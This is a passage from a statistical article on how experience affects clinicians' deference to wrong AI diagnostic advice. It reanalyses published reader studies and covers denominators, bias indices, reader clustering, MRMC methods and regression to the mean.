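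Goddard's automation-bias rate of 5.2% is the number of harmful switches divided by all decisions. Dividing by the wrong-advice cases instead gives 17.3%. But doctors can only make a harmful switch if their first answer was correct, so the right denominator is the number of correct first answers that were followed by wrong advice. We can estimate that number. The doctors' first answer was correct in 262 decisions, and Goddard randomised which scenarios came with wrong advice, so about 30% of those answers, or 79, should have been followed by wrong advice. That makes the harmful switch rate about 34%. By the same reasoning, the helpful switch rate was about 38%. Both estimates are rough, partly because Goddard sometimes used the doctor's later change to decide whether a first answer without a dosage counted as correct.

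The denominators also affect a test of whether the doctors could tell good advice from bad. Goddard found that 28.4% of the helpful and harmful switches were harmful, close to the 30% of advice that was wrong, and concluded that the doctors did no better than chance. This comparison works only because the doctors were right about half the time at first. Doctors who were right 80% of the time and equally unable to judge the advice would have had far more correct answers to lose than mistakes to fix, so about 63% of their helpful and harmful switches would have been harmful.

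Less experienced doctors switched more, and the correlation between years of experience and number of switches was strong (−0.61). Unaided accuracy probably can't explain this, because it was only weakly correlated with experience (0.23, not statistically significant), so junior and senior doctors should have disagreed with the system about equally often. In this experiment, then, more experienced doctors seem to have deferred less.

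It is less clear that this protected anyone. The 14 doctors with up to 12 years of experience made more harmful switches than the 12 with at least 15 years, but the difference was not significant. Goddard gives a one-sided p-value of 0.07; the two-sided value would be about 0.14. Experience had a slight positive correlation with accuracy before the advice and a slight negative one (−0.19) after it. Neither correlation is distinguishable from zero, but we would expect this pattern if senior doctors resisted good advice along with bad.

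### Students and radiographers

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compared 54 student radiographers with 40 qualified ones. Each participant received three examinations chosen at random from a set of 21 and decided whether the X-rays showed an abnormality. They answered first without the AI, then after seeing a heatmap of the areas that influenced it, and again after seeing its diagnosis and percentage confidence. The AI was right on 12 of the 21 examinations.

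After seeing the AI's diagnosis, students reported changing their minds 32.7% of the time and radiographers 19.3%. The total rate is a reasonable guide to deference here because the two groups had almost the same number of opportunities to switch. According to the published counts, students' first answers conflicted with the AI's diagnosis 54% of the time and radiographers' 53%. These rates are similar because an AI that is right only slightly more than half the time will contradict accurate and inaccurate readers about equally often.

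The effect of wrong advice on accuracy points the same way:

| | Students | Radiographers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaided accuracy, AI wrong | 59.0% | 68.6% |
| Final accuracy, AI wrong | 49.4% | 64.3% |
| Unaided accuracy, AI right | 44.3% | 50.5% |
| Final accuracy, AI right | 57.3% | 65.2% |

When the AI was wrong, radiographers' accuracy fell by 4.3 percentage points and students' by 9.6, although the radiographers had more correct answers to lose. Radiographers also lost a smaller share of their initial accuracy (about 6%, against about 16% for students), and their odds of being right fell less. The choice between points, ratios and odds therefore cannot explain the gap between the groups.

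How the results are averaged matters more. The percentages above are averages that count each examination equally, however many people read it. If we pool all the decisions instead, students' accuracy fell from 81 correct out of 146 to 26 out of 53, a loss of 6.4 percentage points, and radiographers' fell from 66 out of 109 to 22 out of 39, a loss of 4.1. The difference between the groups' losses shrinks from 5.3 points to 2.3.

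Those counts also show that the first answers are about single images, while the final ones are about whole examinations of at least two images each. A fracture may be visible in one view and not in another, so some of the change in accuracy could come from seeing the remaining views.

The study also has a guessing floor. Students' overall unaided accuracy was 49.9%, which is chance level, and radiographers' was 57.4%. The researchers suggest that small screens and showing images one at a time may have lowered the scores. Many of the students' correct first answers must have been lucky guesses, and it is sensible to give up a guess when an AI contradicts it. The students may well have deferred more often, but this is poor evidence that they would defer more when they knew the answer.

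### The otitis media study and its index

*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* is the largest of the three studies, with 259 participants. They viewed 21 photographs of eardrums for 30 seconds each and classified each one as normal, acute infection or fluid without acute infection. They then saw the same images in a new order with made-up AI probabilities, which favoured the wrong diagnosis for three images.

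The researchers summarised the results with an automation-bias index from Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*. If H is the number of harmful switches, K the number of correct first answers that readers kept despite wrong advice, and N the number of all cases, including those with correct advice, then

index = [H ÷ (N − H)] × [(N − K) ÷ K].

Across all participants, H was 174, K was 148 and N was 5,439, which gives 1.2. The index fell steadily with experience, but other measures of the same three images did not:

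| Experience | Unaided accuracy | Accuracy with wrong advice | Points lost | Relative loss | Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | 18 | 51% | 1.4 |
| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% | 16 | 40% | 1.2 |
| 6–10 years | 42% | 27% | 15 | 36% | 1.1 |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | 20 | 36% | 0.9 |

The paper concludes that the most experienced physicians "were not misled by incorrect AI suggestions", yet they lost 20 points, more than any other group. It reaches this conclusion by treating an index of 1 as the threshold for bias, as Campagner and colleagues also do. The index equals 1 when H equals K, that is, when readers give up half of their correct answers. Campagner and colleagues mistakenly write that it reaches 1 only when readers keep none of them. The most experienced physicians' index of 0.9 means that they abandoned about 47% of their correct answers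 when the AI contradicted them, compared with about 58% for students.

Could a difference in unaided accuracy alone have moved the index from 1.4 to 0.9? Write h for the harmful switch rate, p for unaided accuracy on the wrong-advice cases and w for the share of all cases with wrong advice. The formula then becomes

index = [h ÷ (1 − h)] × [1 − wp(1 − h)] ÷ [1 − wph].

The first part depends only on h. The rest depends on p, but it stays close to 1 when wrong advice is rare, and in this study w was 3/21. If we hold h at the overall rate of 54% and raise p from the students' 35% to the experienced physicians' 56%, the index stays at 1.18. The difference in unaided accuracy therefore cannot arithmetically account for the difference in the index, and the harmful switch rate must have differed between the groups.

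This would not hold in every study. For readers A and B, with wrong advice in half of 200 cases, the index is 0.34 for A and 0.37 for B even though they defer equally. Campagner and colleagues prefer the index to a simple rate partly because it uses all N cases and so has a larger effective sample. But the extra cases contain no information about how readers respond when wrong advice contradicts a correct answer. In the otitis media study, wrong advice contradicted a correct answer in only 322 of the 5,439 readings.

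Accuracy could still have affected the harmful switch rate indirectly, through guessing. Guessing among three diagnoses gives 33% accuracy, and the students' accuracy on these images was only 35%. If participants either knew a diagnosis or guessed at random, about 93% of the students' correct first answers would have been guesses, compared with 39% for the most experienced physicians. If everyone, whatever their experience, then gave up 60% of correct guesses and 40% of the answers they knew, the index would be 1.4, 1.2, 1.2 and 0.9 for the four groups, close to the reported values of 1.4, 1.2, 1.1 and 0.9.

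Two adjustable rates can easily fit four numbers that fall in order, so the fit is not evidence that guessing caused the decline. It does mean that the index could have fallen with experience even if students and senior physicians were equally likely to defer when they knew the answer, and equally likely to defer when they were guessing. The confidence ratings fit this account only partly. Students were the least confident about these three images (2.9 on a six-point scale), but the most experienced physicians were no more confident than those with up to five years of experience (both 3.3), despite being much more accurate.

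Judging by the study's companion index for rejecting correct advice, the most experienced physicians accepted roughly 58% of the corrections they were offered and students 48%, so the results do not look like the general reluctance to switch in Goddard's experiment. But only three images came with wrong advice, and the researchers acknowledge that those images were harder than the rest, which may have exaggerated the bias. Some of the switches would also have happened without any advice, since participants abandoned 9% of their correct answers even when the AI agreed with them.

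## What small groups of readers can and cannot show

The otitis media study had 259 participants but only three images with wrong advice. Radiology experiments are usually short of readers instead. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (Zhao, Packer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, and found a median of 5.5 readers per study. When the review divided readers by experience, many studies had only one person in a group.

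The claim that experience protects against automation bias is about junior and senior clinicians in general and wrong advice in general, so the evidence for it depends on how many clinicians from each group and how many wrong-advice cases a study includes. A study can have many readings (readers multiplied by cases) even if it has very few clinicians in one group or very few wrong-advice cases.

### The cerebral aneurysm study

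In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in weakened artery walls) on 20 brain scans. Three were residents with 6 to 12 months of neuroradiology experience, three were board-certified radiologists and three were board-certified neuroradiologists. Each read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with commercial AI software and once without.

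On ten scans the AI marked only real aneurysms, and on the other ten it marked at least one harmless structure, such as a loop in an artery. The researchers first showed the readers five examples of correct AI findings to build trust, and told them to look at the AI's marks before the original images. Readers rated each segment of artery from 1 (aneurysm certainly not present) to 4 (certainly present) and said whether the patient needed a follow-up scan. The table shows their answers for the segments the AI wrongly marked.

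| Group | Rated 1 without AI | Rated 1 with AI | p-value for change in ratings | Follow-up scans advised, without and with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 19/30 | 7/30 | 0.002 | 10 and 22 |
| Moderately experienced | 18/30 | 14/30 | 0.18 | 11 and 12 |
| Very experienced | 19/30 | 19/30 | 0.59 | 11 and 9 |

This is better evidence about reliance than the Cologne experiment, because we know how the readers rated the segments without the AI. Working alone, the three groups rated almost the same proportion as unremarkable, but the residents changed their ratings far more when they saw the wrong marks. That counts against a pure skill explanation, because if the residents were misled only by being worse at judging these segments, they should have rated fewer of them as unremarkable when working alone.

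This doesn't entirely rule out skill as an explanation. Across all the scans, the residents found 69% of the aneurysms without the AI, while the other two groups found 97% and 94%. A resident might have given a segment a rating of 1 because they never noticed the loop, while a neuroradiologist might have given the same rating because they noticed the loop and knew what it was. The AI's mark would then show the resident something they hadn't considered, but the neuroradiologist would already have assessed it.

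Not every change in the table is a harmful switch. A reader who moves from 1 to 2 still thinks an aneurysm is unlikely. The residents' specificity (the share of patients without an aneurysm whom they correctly cleared) fell from 81% to 66%, but the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.20). Their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%, so paying attention to the AI also helped them a lot.

Kim and colleagues conclude that very experienced readers are resilient to automation bias. The difference between the groups is large, but each group has only three people.

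### Why thirty readings are not thirty observations

Readings by the same person tend to resemble one another, which statisticians call clustering. A resident who trusts the AI on one scan will probably trust it on the next, so we learn less from the second reading than from a reading by someone new. Dendumrongsup, Plumb and colleagues (2014) write in *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve* that once a radiologist has read 20 cases, researchers learn more by giving the same 20 to a second radiologist than by giving the first one 20 more.

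A standard formula shows how much information clustering removes. If k readers each read m cases, and the correlation between two readings by the same reader is ρ, then

effective number of readings = km ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The aneurysm study has three readers per group and ten wrong-advice cases. The paper does not give ρ, but 0.2 is a plausible value for illustration. At that value, the 30 readings in each group carry as much information as 30 ÷ 2.8, or about 11, independent ones. Adding cases would hardly help, since even 100 per reader would raise the effective number only to about 14, and it could never exceed k ÷ ρ, which is 15. Ten readers with three cases each would also produce 30 readings, but these would carry as much information as about 21 independent ones.

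The group totals also don't show how individual readers differed. Together, the three residents gave 12 fewer ratings of 1 with the AI than without it. If each gave four fewer, that would suggest a shared weakness. But if one gave eight fewer and the others two each, two of the three residents would look much like the moderately experienced readers, who gave four fewer between them, and one person would account for most of the apparent effect of inexperience.

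Three readers per group can prove little, as a permutation test shows. Suppose we score each reader by how far the wrong marks shifted their ratings, and compare three juniors with three seniors. If seniority makes no difference, each of the 20 possible sets of three readers was equally likely to be the juniors. The most extreme result, in which every junior shifted more than every senior, therefore has a 1 in 20 probability. A two-sided test also counts the reverse result, so its p-value cannot be lower than 2/20, or 0.10.

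| Readers in the two groups | Ways to assign the labels | Lowest possible two-sided p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 2 and 3 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 3 and 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 and 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 and 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

An exact test comparing three readers with three others cannot reach the usual 0.05 threshold, however clear the contrast. A t-test on the same six scores could, but it assumes that scores among juniors and among seniors are normally distributed, which nobody can check with three people per group. Researchers still use this design. For example, *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation* compares three junior radiologists with three senior ones.

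The aneurysm study could have done somewhat better by including all nine readers in a single test. There are 1,680 ways to divide nine people into three groups of three, so a test for a steady trend across the groups could in principle give a p-value as low as about 0.001. The paper instead reports a separate test within each group, treating the readings rather than the readers as the sample.

### Wrong-advice cases are a sample too

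The ten wrongly marked scans are also a small sample. Five of the false findings were vascular loops, three were infundibula (funnel-shaped origins of small arteries) and two were perforators (small branches). If residents haven't yet learned to recognise infundibula, their results will depend on how many the researchers happened to include. None of the scans were chosen because the AI had missed an aneurysm, so the study can't show whether experience protects against omission errors.

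Suppose a study has n juniors and n seniors who all read the same m wrong-advice cases. The uncertainty in the measured gap between the groups is then

variance of the gap = 2R/n + C/m + 2E/(nm).

R is the variance in susceptibility among readers of the same seniority. C measures how much the true gap between juniors and seniors varies from case to case, and E covers the remaining variance, such as a reader's inconsistency from day to day. Adding cases reduces the C and E terms but does not change the R term, and adding readers does not change the C term.

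Suppose the standard deviations are 20 percentage points for R, 20 for C and 40 for E. These figures are invented to match a within-reader correlation of 0.2.

| Readers per group | Wrong-advice cases | Standard error of the gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 10 | 20 points |
| 3 | 20 | 18 points |
| 6 | 10 | 15 points |
| 100 | 3 | 12 points |
| 100 | 20 | 5 points |

Doubling the number of readers helps more here than doubling the number of cases, although both produce the same number of readings. But 200 readers with three cases, roughly the design of the otitis media study, do only slightly better than 12 readers with ten cases.

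In the aneurysm study, the share of segments rated 1 fell by 40 points among the inexperienced readers and did not change among the very experienced readers. On the invented figures, that gap is about two standard errors, but with only six readers, a t-test would require about 2.8 for significance. The result is suggestive and worth taking into account, but the evidence is much weaker than the paper's p-value of 0.002 implies.

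### Multi-reader multi-case analysis

Researchers have standard methods for this problem, known as multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) analysis. One common version, which Nancy Obuchowski and Howard Rockette proposed and Stephen Hillis later modified, starts by calculating an accuracy score for each reader in each condition. It then treats each score as a sum:

score = overall average + effect of the AI + reader's general ability + reader's own response to the AI + error from the choice of cases.

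The method treats the readers as a random sample of the radiologists who might have taken part, and the cases as a random sample of possible cases. If the AI helps some readers and hurts others, the average effect might have been different with other readers, so the confidence interval becomes wider. The method also accounts for everyone reading the same cases, since one unusually misleading scan can affect all the scores. To test a claim about experience, researchers need to add a term for how the AI's effect differs between seniority groups, and judge it against the variation among readers within each group.

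The alternative is to treat the readers as fixed, so the conclusions apply only to those individuals. The choice can change the result. *Evaluation of deep‐learning image reconstruction for chest CT examinations* had five observers rate image quality and treated them as fixed because there were so few. When the researchers repeated the analysis treating the readers as random, the confidence intervals widened and some differences were no longer significant. Treating a few readers as fixed is reasonable if the question is about those readers, but a claim about experience is always about a wider group of clinicians.

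Pooling the readings ignores both kinds of clustering. Kim and colleagues calculated that they needed a sample of 208, and considered their 360 readings (nine readers, 20 scans, two readings each) more than enough. But their calculation was for a matched-pair test, whose sample size is the number of pairs, and 360 readings make only 180 pairs. Of these, 90 involve scans with wrong advice, which leaves 30 pairs from three readers in each experience group.

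A more extreme example is *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*, which compared one junior radiologist with one senior. Without the AI, the senior had higher specificity (p = 0.00002). This is good evidence that those two people differ, but it is almost worthless as evidence about juniors and seniors in general, since two colleagues of the same rank might differ just as much.

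*Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) describes software for choosing the numbers of readers and cases. According to *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a Singapore study, Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for conclusions about readers and cases in general. The Singapore study followed this advice with four consultants, four senior residents and nine residents. Four is a minimum for measuring an average effect. A comparison between grades needs at least four readers in each grade, and even four seems very few, judging by the permutation table.

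*Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the US FDA's guidance on software that marks suspicious areas in medical images, recommends that manufacturers justify their number of readers and report confidence intervals that reflect variation among both readers and cases. It does not call for enough statistical power to analyze every subset, unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about one. Its examples are subsets of patients and images, but the same rule makes sense for groups of readers. A study designed to find out whether an AI helps readers on average will rarely be large enough to show which readers it misleads.

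### The brain tumour study and the difference between two p-values

Some researchers relate accuracy to years of experience instead of dividing readers into groups. Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2025), in *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments*, did this with 11 consultant radiologists who had 5 to 20 years of experience. The radiologists predicted, from MRI scans taken without a contrast agent, whether a tumour would light up after the patient received one. Each radiologist judged 100 cases alone, then again within the same week with an AI's prediction.

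Average accuracy rose from 69.8% to 74.3% with the AI. Years of experience significantly predicted accuracy with the AI (R² = 0.378, p < 0.05) but not without it (R² = 0.156, p = 0.23). R² is the share of the variation in accuracy that a straight-line fit accounts for. Ruffle and colleagues conclude that the AI strengthened the relationship between experience and accuracy, and suggest that on hard, specialised tasks experience may predict how much AI helps. They say this challenges an earlier analysis of 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays, which found that experience did not reliably predict this.

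But one significant result and one non-significant result do not show that the two relationships differ. With 11 readers, an R² of 0.156 corresponds to a correlation of 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.27 to 0.80. The correlation when readers used the AI is 0.61, which is inside that range, so experience may have mattered just as much before they had the AI.

The right test is whether the slope with AI differs from the slope without it, where a slope is the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, associated with each extra year of experience. Because the same radiologists worked in both conditions, the researchers can calculate each radiologist's gain in accuracy with AI and regress it on years of experience. The slope of that regression equals the slope with AI minus the slope without it. The paper does not report this test.

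The published figures allow a rough version. A slope equals the correlation multiplied by the spread of accuracy and divided by the spread of years. The years are the same in both conditions. The confidence interval for average accuracy was 8.1 points wide without the AI and 6.4 with it, which suggests that the radiologists' scores were about 79% as spread out with the AI. The ratio of the slopes is therefore about

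(0.61 ÷ 0.39) × 0.79 ≈ 1.23.

The line was only about a quarter steeper with the AI, and roughly half of the rise in R² came from the scores being closer together. On these figures, the slopes differ by less than one standard error, even under the most favourable assumption about how closely each radiologist's two scores were related. With 11 readers, they would have to differ by about 2.3 standard errors for the difference to be significant.

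This doesn't show that experience is irrelevant to the gain. With eleven readers, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a relationship only if the true correlation between experience and gain is at least about 0.76, which would be very strong. Detecting a correlation of 0.4 would take about 47 readers, and one of 0.3 about 85. The study's analysis of experience also doesn't separate correct from wrong advice, so even a clear difference in slopes would not show who resists the AI's mistakes.

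The aneurysm paper makes the same error when it contrasts a significant change among inexperienced readers with non-significant changes in the other groups. This error is common well beyond radiology. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* found that researchers who claimed to compare a treatment's effects on males and females tested the difference between those effects only 29% of the time. In most of the remaining cases, they compared a significant result in one sex with a non-significant result in the other.

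### Cut-offs and selective publication

Researchers also disagree about who counts as experienced. In the studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, a radiologist with five years of experience is "junior" in some, while another puts anyone with more than three years in its highest group. One study's "junior" radiologists include someone with 13 years. In the aneurysm study, the moderately experienced readers had 2 to 3 years of neuroradiology experience and the very experienced readers had 4 to 14, so a reader with 4 years was grouped with one who had 14 rather than one who had 3.

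Small reader studies are hard to combine. Singh, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, pooled studies of lung nodule detection and found that AI raised junior readers' sensitivity by 17.4 percentage points. The only study with separate results for senior readers showed a gain of 11 points. Singh and colleagues warn against reading the gap as a difference between juniors and seniors, because the original studies defined the groups inconsistently. They also note that their confidence intervals are probably too narrow, since none of the studies reported how strongly readings by the same person were correlated.

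An experience cut-off loses information even when everyone agrees on it. If accuracy changes steadily with years of experience, and those years are normally distributed, splitting readers at the median loses about as much information as dropping more than a third of them. If researchers choose the cut-off after seeing the results, they also get several attempts at finding a difference. Nine readers ranked by experience can be divided in eight places, and two or three of those divisions may look defensible afterwards.

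Selective reporting can make chance differences look like a real pattern. If 20 studies compare juniors with seniors and there is no real difference, on average one will still find a significant gap by chance. That study is more likely to mention experience in its abstract, and the other 19 may not report the comparison. Nobody knows how many reader studies have tested for an effect of experience without reporting the result.

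Even when the effect is real, this kind of selection exaggerates it. Suppose wrong advice lowers juniors' accuracy by 10 percentage points more than seniors', and a study measures that gap with a standard error of 20 points, as in the example with three readers per group. At the usual 5% threshold, the measured gap will be significant only if it is at least 39 points in either direction. This will happen in about 8% of studies, and all of them will overstate the size of the true gap by a factor of nearly four or more. About one in eleven of the significant results will also point the wrong way, making seniors look more vulnerable than juniors.

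## Regression to the mean when readers are ranked by their own scores

Because job titles are only a rough guide to skill, researchers may prefer to measure each reader's unaided accuracy and relate it to the gain with AI. This addresses the question more directly but introduces a new error. A score on 30 or 40 cases depends partly on luck, and researchers usually calculate the gain by subtracting that same score from the score with AI. A reader who happens to miss a few cases without the AI gets a low baseline and will probably do better next time whether or not the AI helps.

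This is regression to the mean, which has misled medical researchers before. In many trials of blood pressure drugs, pressure fell most in the patients who started with the highest pressure, and researchers concluded that the drugs were more potent in those patients. Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013) report in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* that the pattern disappeared under more appropriate analysis.

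### Why a useless aid seems to help the weakest readers

Let A be a reader's true unaided accuracy, meaning the share they would get right over a very large number of similar cases. The measured baseline is

x₁ = A + e₁,

where e₁ is luck. If the reader's true gain with the AI is G, the aided score is x₂ = A + G + e₂, and the measured gain is

x₂ − x₁ = G + e₂ − e₁.

The same e₁ is added in the baseline and subtracted in the gain, so bad luck lowers the baseline and raises the apparent gain by the same amount.

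Now suppose that G has no relation to A, and that luck on one reading is independent of luck on the other. Fontanari and Santos (2025), in *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction*, use a model of this kind for animal studies. In that model, the slope of measured gain on measured baseline is

slope = −variance of e₁ ÷ (variance of A + variance of e₁) = R − 1.

R is repeatability, the share of the variance in measured baseline scores that comes from true differences between readers. The slope is zero when the scores contain no luck (R = 1) and −1 when they are all luck (R = 0).

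For example, suppose readers average 85% and each reads 30 cases without the AI. The variance due to luck is about 0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 30, which gives a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. If the readers' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points, then

R = 5² ÷ (5² + 6.5²) ≈ 0.37,

and the slope with a useless aid is −0.63. A reader who scores 75%, 10 points below average, probably had some bad luck, and our best estimate of their true accuracy is 81.3%. On the next set of cases they will therefore seem to gain 6.3 points from an aid that does nothing. A reader who scores 95% will seem to lose 6.3 points.

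More cases reduce the problem, but slowly:

| Unaided cases per reader | R | Slope with a useless aid | Apparent gain of a reader 10 points below average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.16 | −0.84 | 8.4 points |
| 30 | 0.37 | −0.63 | 6.3 points |
| 100 | 0.66 | −0.34 | 3.4 points |
| 500 | 0.91 | −0.09 | 0.9 points |

The first row matters for automation bias because reader studies often have only about ten wrong-advice cases. The artefact also grows when the readers are more alike in true accuracy. If a study recruits only consultants, and their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 points, the slope with 30 cases becomes −0.83.

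Sorting readers into "weak" and "strong" groups by their baseline scores does not avoid regression to the mean. Sports scientists often divide athletes this way, and Swinton (2023) gives a formula for the resulting bias in *The influence of baseline capability on intervention effects in strength and conditioning*. With 30 cases per reader and a cut-off at the average score, the weaker half would seem to gain about 8 points more than the stronger half from an aid that had no effect. If the cut-off separated the top tenth from everyone else, the false difference would be about 10 points.

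Comparing readers by job title avoids this bias. Title doesn't depend on luck in the test, so good and bad luck tend to balance out within each grade. But titles may be a poor guide to skill. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, senior residents had an unaided accuracy of 76.1% and junior residents 75.8%, and the senior residents caught slightly fewer of the cancers (55.4% against 56.9%). If those two groups responded differently to AI, diagnostic skill would be an unlikely explanation, and we could learn little from the comparison about how skill affects the response to AI.

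### Coupling and chance

Regression to the mean is easy to confuse with mathematical coupling, which occurs when one variable is part of another. A reader's gain is the aided score minus the unaided baseline, so baseline and gain are coupled even when researchers measure both scores perfectly. If the unaided and aided scores were unrelated but equally spread out, the correlation between baseline and gain would be −0.71. This figure comes from a paper on stroke recovery, *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* (Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues, 2022).

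The false part of the relationship between baseline and gain comes from chance error in the baseline scores, not from coupling itself. If scores were measured perfectly, the slope of gain on baseline would be the true slope. For example, if aided accuracy were then unrelated to unaided accuracy, the weakest readers really would have gained the most.

This distinction affects the choice of statistical test. To deal with coupling, some researchers randomly shuffle the second scores among participants and check whether the observed relationship is stronger than the shuffled ones. Fontanari and Santos object that shuffling tests against a true slope of −1, where participants' final scores don't depend on their first scores. A reader study should instead test against a true slope of zero, where skilled and unskilled readers gain equally.

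### An experiment with a spare baseline

*Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) shows the artefact in real data. The study recruited 58 volunteers, who were not clinicians, from an online science game in which players judge whether blood is flowing or stalled in videos of mouse brains. Each volunteer judged 40 videos alone and later judged 40 others with a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. The correlation between volunteers' accuracy alone and their gain in accuracy with the AI was −0.59.

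Some of this relationship is probably real, because weaker volunteers had more mistakes for the AI to correct. But the researchers used the unaided score both to calculate each volunteer's gain and to sort the volunteers into low, middle and high performers. The volunteers had already judged 20 practice videos without the AI, so we can recalculate the gains from those scores, which were not used for sorting.

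| Group | Practice score | Unaided score used for sorting | Score with AI | Gain over unaided score | Gain over practice score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 53% | 51% | 67% | 16 points | 14 points |
| Middle | 68% | 68% | 74% | 6 points | 6 points |
| High | 83% | 88% | 88% | 0 points | 5 points |

The low group's advantage over the high group falls from 16 points to 9. The recalculation is rough, because the volunteers received feedback during practice and the high group had only nine people. The weaker volunteers still seem to have gained more, but by much less than in the original comparison. The recalculation also weakens the conclusion that the AI made no difference to the best performers.

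Inkpen and colleagues suggest that people who ignored the AI often got worse. Six volunteers said they had ignored it, and four of them scored lower in the aided stage than in the unaided one. But one of the volunteers they quote fell from 60% to 55%, which is two more mistakes in 40 videos. The same person's scores could easily differ by twice that much by chance alone.

### The same data with and without the artefact

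The brain tumour study challenged the conclusions of an analysis of 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays. That analysis demonstrates regression to the mean more directly. The radiologists rated the probability of each abnormality from 0 to 100, and the analysts scored each answer by its distance from a reference probability set by specialists. The analysts then calculated the slope of the gain with AI against unaided error in two ways.

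When the analysts used all the cases to measure both unaided error and the gain from the AI, the slope was 0.309, or 0.357 after a correction for attenuation, and both estimates were highly significant (p < 0.001). A radiologist whose unaided error was one point larger than a colleague's therefore seemed to gain about a third of a point more from the AI. When the analysts used different cases for the two measurements, the slope was still positive but no longer significant.

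The slopes are positive here because the analysts measured error instead of accuracy, so a gain equals unaided error minus aided error. Bad luck without the AI raises both the unaided error and the apparent gain, so the slope with a useless aid is 1 − R instead of R − 1. In both cases, weaker readers seem to gain more. The analysts repeated the comparison with the area under the ROC curve, which reflects how well a reader separates patients who have a condition from those who don't. Higher scores are better on this measure, so the false slope was negative, as expected. It too was no longer significant when they separated the cases.

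The true slope may still differ from zero. The analysts' estimate of R was about 0.87 (0.309 / 0.357), so by the formula above luck should have produced a slope of only about 0.13. The rest of the 0.309 might reflect a real tendency for weaker radiologists to gain more, though the separated analysis could not distinguish this tendency from zero. The comparison does show that we cannot use the p < 0.001 from the first analysis to judge whether such a tendency exists.

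### Split sampling, step by step

Measuring a reader's baseline on some cases and the gain on others is called split sampling. The simplest version divides the cases into halves, but this wastes data, because each reader's baseline then rests on only half of the unaided cases. The chest X-ray analysts left out one case at a time instead. Expressed in terms of accuracy, the procedure is:

1. Set aside one of the cases that a reader judged without the AI.
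2. Calculate the reader's unaided accuracy on all their other unaided cases. If they read 30 cases, this baseline uses 29.
3. Calculate the gain as the reader's aided score minus their unaided score on the case set aside. If they also read that case with the AI, use that answer as the aided score. Otherwise, use their average over the cases they did read with it.
4. Repeat this for every unaided case and every reader, so that a reader with 30 cases contributes 30 pairs of baseline and gain.
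5. Fit a line through all the pairs, and calculate standard errors that allow for pairs from the same reader or the same case being alike.

The false slope disappears because the gain is measured on the case set aside and the baseline on the other 29, so the same luck no longer affects both.

This works only if luck on one case is independent of luck on another. If a radiologist read all the unaided cases on a bad day, tiredness would lower the score on both the case set aside and the other 29, and part of the artefact would return. Chiolero and colleagues make a similar point about taking a second blood pressure reading soon after the first. Spreading the unaided cases over several sessions and setting aside a whole session at a time would help.

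Split sampling leaves a second problem, called attenuation. Luck still affects the baseline scores, which makes the differences between readers harder to measure and shrinks any real slope towards zero. On average, the estimated slope is the true slope multiplied by R.

To correct for this, researchers first estimate the variance due to luck in each reader's baseline as the squared standard error of that reader's average over cases. They subtract the mean of these estimates from the variance of the measured baselines, which leaves the variance of true accuracy. R is the variance of true accuracy divided by the variance of the measured baselines, and researchers divide the slope and its standard error by R. In the 30-case example, the measured variance is 67.5 and luck accounts for 42.5 of it, so R is 25 ÷ 67.5, or 0.37.

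To see what these steps do to a real relationship, suppose that every reader defers to the AI in 30% of disagreements, whether the advice is right or wrong. In the simple model used earlier, a reader with unaided accuracy a, working with an AI of accuracy b, has a true gain of

q(b − a),

where q is the deference rate. The true slope of gain on unaided accuracy is therefore −q, or −0.30.

| | Useless aid | Everyone defers 30% of the time |
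| --- | --- | --- |
| True slope | 0 | −0.30 |
| Same cases for baseline and gain | −0.63 | −0.74 |
| Split sampling | 0 | −0.11 |
| Split sampling, corrected for attenuation | 0 | −0.30 |

Researchers need to split the cases before correcting the slope for attenuation. Without the split, the correction would turn the useless aid's slope of −0.63 into −1.70, and a reader 10 points below average would appear to gain 17 points. The correction also doesn't make a nonsignificant slope significant, because the standard error grows in proportion to the slope. If a split-sample slope of −0.11 has a standard error of 0.08, the corrected slope of −0.30 has a standard error of about 0.22.

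The right-hand column also shows that a negative slope, even perfectly estimated, doesn't mean that weaker readers are more deferential. Everyone here defers equally, as Readers A and B did earlier.

### When there are only two scores per reader

Split sampling needs results for individual cases, but many papers give only one unaided and one aided score per reader. Statisticians have long argued over how to analyze such data.

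| Method | Calculation | What it estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oldham's method | Correlate the gain with the average of the two scores | Whether the gain is related to accuracy midway between unaided and aided |
| Blomqvist's correction | (Raw slope + 1 − R) ÷ R | The slope of true gain on true unaided accuracy |
| Adjustment for baseline | Predict the aided score from the unaided score and the reader's group | The difference between groups at the same unaided score |

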